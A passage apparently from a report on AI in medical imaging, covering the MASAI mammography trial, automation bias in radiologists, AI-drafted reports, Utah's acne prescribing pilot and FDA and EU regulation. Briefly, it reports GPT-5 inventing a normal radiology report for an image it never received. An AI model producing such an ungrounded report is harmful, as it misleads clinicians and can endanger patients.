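| 10 | Two | The score and marks on suspicious areas |

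The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were told to display the marks only after reading the images themselves. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were supposed to recall the woman for further tests unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they were willing to overrule the software.

The software failed to analyse 342 women's scans, and these went through ordinary double reading. This is a safe default because a missing score isn't treated as a low score.

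### More cancers found in fewer readings

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. The positive predictive value of a recall rose from 25.5% to 30.5% because more cancers were detected while the number of false alarms barely changed.

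Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and a woman who has surgery for one is harmed by the treatment without benefiting from it. Doctors call the detection of such tumours overdiagnosis.

Hernström and colleagues' results are mostly reassuring about overdiagnosis. Each group had only three of the least aggressive cancers confined to the milk ducts, and the AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group. But 33 of the AI group's 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, usually the slowest-growing grade, so some of them may have been overdiagnosed.

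### Why cancers between screenings matter most

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a woman has a clear screening result and before her next screening is due, or within two years if she has no further screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that these cancers are typically more aggressive. The number of interval cancers shows how well screening works because it includes the cancers that screening should have caught. Finding more harmless cancers can raise a programme's detection rate, but it won't reduce the number of interval cancers.

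Researchers can also use interval cancers to find misses that would otherwise stay hidden. An aggressive cancer that a radiologist misses will usually grow until the woman notices it, and researchers can then find it in a cancer registry. By contrast, the offences that Queensland's traffic software misses usually stay hidden.

In the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI as no worse than double reading if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. Lund University's headline of "fewer missed cancer cases" fits the raw count, but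 the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Gommers and colleagues calculated it by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 338/(338 + 82). Most of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, even if every extra cancer it found was harmless.

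Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found many of the others, and finding those earlier may have helped. Some might never have caused harm. The next round of screening could help distinguish these possibilities, since it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the trial mainly detected them earlier. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

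A reduction of 11, if real, would be more impressive than it looks, because radiologists can't prevent most interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). If the Swedish proportion was similar, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group were visible to a radiologist at screening.

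### Radiologists who follow wrong suggestions

The MASAI researchers showed radiologists the AI's risk scores to create what they called a "beneficial bias", so that the radiologists would look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. Influencing radiologists in this way is harmful when the AI is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this harm by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

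| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is strong evidence of automation bias, which affected even the very experienced radiologists. When the AI's suggested rating was too high, the inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than the others to follow it. In a clinic, following such a rating could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

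These figures compare radiologists' results after correct and incorrect suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, far more often than a hospital would accept. If an AI system gave the wrong rating in 5% of cases and radiologists responded as they did here, the inexperienced ones would rate about 77% of scans correctly and the very experienced ones about 80%.

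However, people may become less alert when errors are rarer, a problem the NTSB raised after the Tempe crash. A radiologist who has seen 500 good suggestions in a row may check the next one less carefully than one who has seen ten.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm on a scan, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment is weak evidence that the AI's false alarms don't influence experts.

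### When the AI marks nothing

An AI system can also mislead a radiologist by leaving a cancer unmarked. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included unusually many AI errors, so the drop may be smaller in practice.

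This is a particular concern for a system like the one in MASAI, because a cancer that the software scores as low risk gets only one reader, and having already seen the score can make that reader less suspicious. Some women in the trial may well have been harmed in this way. Their cancers would generally have surfaced later as interval cancers, but the AI group had no more of those than the other group, so any such misses were apparently offset by cancers that the AI helped radiologists find.

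Radiologists may also get worse at working without AI. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, endoscopists working without AI found at least one precancerous bowel growth in 28.4% of examinations before their centres started using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. If the effect is real, it weakens the usual backup plan, which is for doctors to work alone when the software fails.

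### What might reduce automation bias

AI's errors can mislead even doctors trained to use it. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received ordinary advice from a language model, and half received advice with serious errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the errors' effect.

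Explanations could help doctors if they make the AI's errors easier to spot. But many are approximations that a program produces after the AI has reached its answer, and a persuasive one may increase a doctor's trust without helping the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones. A vision-language model's written reasons have the same weakness.

Having doctors form their own opinion first may be more promising. MASAI did this in part by hiding the marks until the end of each reading, although the radiologists could already see the risk score. The trial tested the procedure as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the delay helped. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning radiologists to see the marks before or after their own reading, then comparing how often each group follows wrong marks.

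In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Warning doctors about AI in particular may therefore not help much, and giving them a quick way to check suggestions could be more useful.

### When AI drafts the report

Transpara scores and marks mammograms, but a vision-language model can draft the radiologist's whole report. The radiologist then edits the draft and signs it.

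A draft report is harder to check than a mark on an image. If the software circles a small lump, the radiologist can look at that spot and decide within seconds. If a draft reads "no abnormality", the radiologist has to examine the entire image to check it, which takes about as much looking as writing the report from scratch. The time a radiologist can safely save is therefore mostly typing time, and one who saves much more than that may be looking less carefully.

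Drafts can also change which findings a radiologist misses without changing how many. Suppose 1,000 X-rays each show one important finding, and a radiologist working alone would miss 10% of them, or 100. A model's drafts include 800 of the findings and omit the other 200. With the drafts, the radiologist misses 2% of the included findings (16) and 42% of the omitted ones (84), which is still 100 in total.

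| | Findings | Missed with drafts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Included in the draft | 800 | 16 |
| Left out of the draft | 200 | 84 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

The total is the same as before, but most of the misses now come from the model's mistakes. If the model is especially bad at detecting small collapsed lungs, patients with that condition will be worse off even though the average patient isn't. In a 2025 *JAMA Network Open* study of AI-drafted radiograph reports, Northwestern researchers measured the time saved and reviewed report quality. Neither measure would reveal the problem in this example. Reviewers would need to compare each finished report with its draft and count how often the radiologist corrected an omission.

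A hospital also can't assume that a radiologist will notice when the model never received the image and invented a normal report, as GPT-5 did in the Stanford team's test. The radiologist will catch this only by reading the image carefully. If the patient's lungs are healthy, even a careful reading may not reveal the fault, because the invented report will match the image.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without it. The median score for their reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation. GPT-4 is now old, and a better model would give better advice, but doctors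 might still not recognise when that advice is right.

### Utah's acne pilot

A pilot in Utah goes further by letting AI prescribe treatment, with less supervision at each stage. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

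| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians must each approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. Tying each reduction in supervision to measured results is sensible, as long as the measurements can detect the errors that matter.

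The first 100 patients are too few to establish much. If none has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If physicians agree with 95 of the 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 11%. This uncertainty matters less for acne than it would for chemotherapy, and the company describes acne treatment as low risk.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether the AI is right. The two physicians review a prescription the AI has already written, so automation bias could raise the agreement rate. A better test would have the physicians examine the scan and choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

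A program can also reach a high agreement rate without using the scan. Suppose one applicant in 200 has a different skin disease that looks like acne. A program that ignored the scans but treated everyone else correctly from their questionnaires would agree with careful physicians 99.5% of the time. Nolla could check for this by pairing the same questionnaire with another patient's scan and seeing whether the prescription changes when it should.

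In the third stage, a random sample would be slow to reveal rare errors. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 were wrong, there would be a 35% chance that none of the 10 was in that month's sample. Reviewing every side effect will catch some of the errors the sample misses, but a patient with the wrong diagnosis may stop using the app after failing to get better.

Utah's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months from launch and states that it is not an endorsement. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. This gives the company a financial reason to look for errors that the sample misses.

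### From a tested detector to a general model

MASAI tested one version of Transpara with one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, so its results apply most directly to that setup. Inexperienced radiologists might have followed more of the AI's mistakes. Other screening studies give some reason to expect similar benefits elsewhere. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two in which radiologists using AI found 17% and 18% more cancers, although neither was randomised.

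Even an update to the same software can change its performance. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI, or one close to it, with a newer version on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result, the share stayed at about 45%.

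The MASAI trial could safely send most scans to a single radiologist because Transpara's scores reliably separated high-risk scans from low-risk ones. A hospital can't assume that a general vision-language model's confidence will sort patients equally well, because many of these models express nearly as much confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Good results on medical benchmarks don't show that it will, since models can answer many of the questions without the images.

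A specialised system isn't necessarily reliable. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. According to Sánchez, researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alarms were false. Doctors see alarms one patient at a time, so it is hard for them to notice this pattern.

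The findings on automation bias probably carry over to general models better than the benefits do, because the findings are about how people respond to advice. Fluent reports could make the bias worse, although researchers have not directly tested this.

The MASAI trial needed about 100,000 women to answer one main question about one disease, because fewer than two women in 1,000 had an interval cancer. Researchers can't run a trial of that size for each of the hundreds of conditions that a report-drafting model covers. Hospitals could start with the conditions that are most dangerous to miss, and have a radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the draft. But for a condition that appears in one scan in 1,000, a sample of 20,000 would contain only about 20 cases.

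## What medical-device and AI law asks of software that reads images

The law regulates software mainly by what its maker intends it to do, so products built on similar models can face very different rules. For example, an American patient can upload a chest X-ray to a general chatbot and get an answer, but no company appears to have federal authorisation to sell hospitals a program that drafts the radiologist's report on the same X-ray.

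### When software counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

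- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

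Software that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, however well it explains its answers. The FDA's definition of a medical image also covers pictures taken for non-medical purposes if the software analyses them for a medical one, such as a holiday photograph that a program examines for skin cancer.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a recommended diagnosis, which a professional then reviews. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this program, but it would if the program also analysed the image to produce the findings. This gives text-only language models an opening in radiology. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the radiology researcher Bill Lotter expects little change for ordinary imaging AI.

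Software that doesn't read images can also be a medical device. A program that searches medical records for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is a device because the doctor has too little time to review the basis for the alarm. The FDA cites automation bias, which it expects to be worse when a decision is urgent.

### Why a general assistant can escape review

Software that advises patients can't use the exemption for clinicians' software, but it is still a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A company that sells a general assistant for writing emails, planning meals and explaining photographs can say it doesn't intend the product for medical use, even if many customers upload their scans. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview.

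The law is less clear on chatbots marketed for health. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, promising to help users understand test results while stating that it was not a diagnostic tool. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, argues that a maker cannot escape regulation just by stating what it intends its product to do. This seems right for a product whose name and advertising invite medical questions, but it is harder to apply to a general assistant that answers questions about X-rays only because it answers questions about any picture.

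FDA slides on generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text or images, list open-ended inputs and outputs as an obstacle to defining a product's intended use. The agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI in August 2026, but it did not settle which generative functions count as medical devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

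Most of the mirages and ungrounded answers that researchers have measured came from general models, so the products with the best-documented problems are often the ones that no device regulator has reviewed.

### The evidence behind a clearance

Most imaging AI reaches the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. If no suitable earlier device exists, the maker can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category of device. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of 1,430 AI devices (96%) came through 510(k), and that the FDA's radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of them.

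A new device can be equivalent to a mediocre earlier one, so equivalence alone doesn't show that patients benefit. The FDA therefore usually expects performance tests as well. In a standalone test, the maker runs the software on scans with known diagnoses and calculates its sensitivity and specificity. In a reader study, radiologists interpret the same scans with and without the software. A reader study can reveal automation bias if it includes enough scans that the software got wrong and reports the results for them separately. Very few products have evidence from a randomised trial as large as MASAI.

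The FDA's regulation on software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue, 21 CFR 892.2080, requires enough test cases to estimate performance in important subsets, including subsets defined by how the images were acquired. The labelling must also warn users about situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality.

Meeting the first requirement takes a large test. If a program detects 90 of 100 collapsed lungs, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 83% to 94%. If the 100 cases are split equally among five makes of scanner and the program detects 18 of the 20 from one make, the interval for that make is about 70% to 97%, so a serious weakness on one make could easily go unnoticed.

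### What makers publish, and what they recall

Hospitals often can't check this evidence for themselves. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 devices. The summaries for 93 devices reported no testing at more than one site, and 126 devices had only retrospective tests, which use existing scans. Among the summaries that stated a sample size, the median was 300.

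A later review, *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024) by Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues, found similar gaps. It found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised devices (43%), and only 22 had been through a randomised trial. The FDA may have seen results that the makers never published, so the lack of a publication doesn't prove that a device wasn't tested. But without published results, a hospital with an unusual scanner or patient population can't tell whether the tests apply to it.

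Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Early recalls suggest that some faults could have been found before sale, although a company that monitors its product closely will also find faults sooner.

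The recall figures can't show how often software misses disease. Staff notice a frozen screen, but when the program and the radiologist both miss a small tumour, the software's failure may go unreported. If the tumour is found a year later, the hospital may record the miss as the radiologist's error.

### Changing a model after clearance

A company may want to update its AI model several times a year. The FDA normally requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but a company can get advance permission through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, the tests the company will run, and the results that would allow a release.

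Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them. By 2025, 10.2% of new AI clearances included one, according to IntuitionLabs. In the second quarter of 2026, the FDA authorised 86 AI devices, and 12 of their records mentioned a plan, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

A plan for updating a model protects patients only if its tests can detect the relevant failure. In Zafar and colleagues' experiments, one model scored slightly higher on medical questions after retraining but changed its answers less often when the image was replaced or scrambled. A plan that tested only accuracy would have allowed that update. Requiring the model to pass a counterfactual image test before release would have caught the change.

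Many new products also depend on a model that another company owns and can change without involving the device maker. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to such changes. It also suggests a voluntary file in which the model's developer could give the agency confidential information about training data, known failures and updates. A developer may see little reason to disclose this, so device makers will probably need contracts that fix the model's version or guarantee notice before it changes.

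### More monitoring in exchange for less testing?

After sale, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but only once someone has recognised a problem. The discussion paper explores adding repeated benchmark tests, independent clinicians' reviews of samples of real outputs, and checks for gradual changes in performance. In return, the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale.

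Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one population, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but the argument has merit because even a large study can't cover every hospital.

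The value of monitoring depends heavily on how it is done. Suppose a hospital group takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, 500 of which show a collapsed lung. If an update raises the share of collapsed lungs that the software misses from 10% to 20%, it will miss 50 more a year. Clinicians who review a random 1% of the X-rays will see about five collapsed lungs a year. On average, the software will have missed one of those five after the update, compared with half of one before it, a difference far too small to notice.

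Running the updated software on a stored set of 500 X-rays with collapsed lungs would reveal the problem immediately, because the misses would rise from about 50 to about 100. It wouldn't reveal problems caused by a new scanner or failed uploads, so a monitoring programme also needs to check the software in use. Neither check justifies skipping a test that the maker could have run before the software was used on patients.

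Hospitals and developers also disagree about who should do this work. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Developers know more about training and updates, but only the hospital may know that it has replaced a scanner or changed the software that sends images to the model.

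The discussion paper drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The paper has no legal force. The FDA's page on it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions.

### Has the FDA authorised an AI that drafts radiology reports?

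In September 2026 a spokesperson for the health department, which includes the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. By early December the FDA did not appear to have authorised a report-drafting product. Several companies have received a "breakthrough" designation, which gives them closer contact with the FDA during development and faster review but doesn't allow them to sell the product.

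| Product | What it does | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth's chest X-ray software | Detects and locates abnormalities | Cleared, reported in September |
| Cognita CXR | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, March |
| Aidoc First Read | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, June |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Drafts radiology reports | Breakthrough designation, November |

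DeepHealth's product is built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. But it performs the familiar function of finding and locating abnormalities, according to *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026). *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) identifies Cognita CXR as a vision-language model.

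One clearance seems to conflict with the department's statement. UpDoc received 510(k) clearance in December 2025 for what it calls the first medical software with a patient-facing large language model, according to McGuireWoods. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, so the department may not count it as generative. The product handles patient follow-up between visits and doesn't draft radiology reports.

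In its company statement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), Harrison.ai reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study and that they contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. These early figures are promising, but the statement gives no figure for findings that radiologists overlooked because the draft left them out.

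One method in the FDA's paper, "shadow deployment", could help here. The software processes real patients' scans, but nobody treating them sees the output. Researchers can then compare its drafts with reports by radiologists who have not seen them, and count the drafts' omissions. They would still need a reader study to learn how many of those omissions a radiologist would correct.

### Two laws for medical software in Europe

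Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies also depends on the maker's intended purpose, as shown by its labels, instructions and advertising, so a general assistant can fall outside it in much the same way. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally at least Class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes, and is classed higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For Class IIa and above, an independent organisation designated by a government, called a notified body, must assess the product before sale. The manufacturer must support its claims with a clinical evaluation and keep monitoring the product afterwards.

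The AI Act adds a second set of requirements for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Most software that reads medical images will meet this test. The manufacturer can cover both laws in one set of technical documents, and the notified body checks compliance with both together.

Three of the Act's articles bear most directly on wrong or ungrounded answers:

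- Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and to test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, with the accuracy figures stated in the instructions, and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults.

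The articles set sensible aims but leave the thresholds to the provider and to technical standards. A company could state an accuracy figure from a test whose questions give away the answers. Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since wrong advice misled even physicians who had completed a course on AI.

The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and changed the dates on which they start to apply.

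| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, including parts of road traffic management | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that legislators wanted the necessary standards to be ready first. The new law also clarifies the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These systems generally have to comply only once their design changes significantly, so a hospital could be using software in 2029 that has never met the Act's requirements, although the Medical Device Regulation applies throughout.

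### Cars and traffic systems under the AI Act

Vehicle law, rather than the Act, mostly governs AI in cars. AI used as a safety component of a car can count as high-risk, but Articles 9, 14 and 15 don't apply to it directly. The European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future technical rules under the EU's vehicle approval laws. A driverless taxi in Europe therefore has to meet the vehicle standards described earlier.

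The EU AI Act lists AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic as high-risk, and the full requirements will apply to it from December 2027. Software that closes a tunnel when it detects a crash would probably qualify. A camera that detects drivers using phones is harder to classify, because it produces evidence for fines and doesn't control traffic. It might fall under the Act's separate list of law enforcement uses, depending on who operates it and for what purpose. If neither category applies, the high-risk rules won't protect a driver who is fined because the camera mistook scratching his head for holding a phone.

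### Would the rules catch the failures?

None of these rules explicitly requires a no-image test. The table compares the rules with four checks that would address failures in the medical studies. The middle column is based on Innolitics' account of the ten kinds of test in the FDA's discussion paper.

| Check | FDA rules now | FDA discussion paper | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-image test | Not required | Not listed | Not named |
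| Check for missing or unusable input | Some labelling must warn about poor images | Not listed separately | General duty to limit the effects of faults |
| Stated abstention rate | Not required | Tests of calibration and deferral, but no set rate | Not required |
| Results by hospital and scanner | Some devices need enough cases for each type of image acquisition | Subgroups of patients, not scanners | Data must suit the setting, but no set breakdown |

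The FDA's clearest statement on missing input is in its January guidance, which recommends that software alert the professional to missing, corrupted or unexpected data. But this recommendation is part of the fourth criterion for exempt software, and software that analyses images can't be exempt. An FDA reviewer can still ask the maker of an imaging device how the device handles a failed upload. In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to reduce the risks from a single fault, which seems to include a lost image.

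The lack of a no-image test matters little for older imaging software. A detector that receives only a mammogram has no question or patient history to guess from, and a program that always answered "no cancer" would score zero on the usual measure of sensitivity. A detector might still rely on the wrong part of the image, such as a mark that one hospital adds to its scans, which is a reason to report results by hospital.

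Report-drafting software is more at risk of relying on earlier text instead of the current image. Harrison.ai's product uses the patient's clinical history and earlier reports as well as the current image. If a patient's last report describes a small, stable lump in the lung, a program could copy the old finding and usually be right. But it would miss any lump that had grown, which is what the repeat scan is meant to detect.

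A maker could test for this by swapping in a scan that shows a larger lump, or by removing the scan and checking that the software does not draft a report. Both tests could use scans the maker already has, so they need no new patients.

The FDA could require such tests without a new law. If the first report-drafting product goes through the De Novo route, the agency will normally write special controls for the new category, as it did for software that flags urgent scans. Later products in the category would have to meet the same controls.
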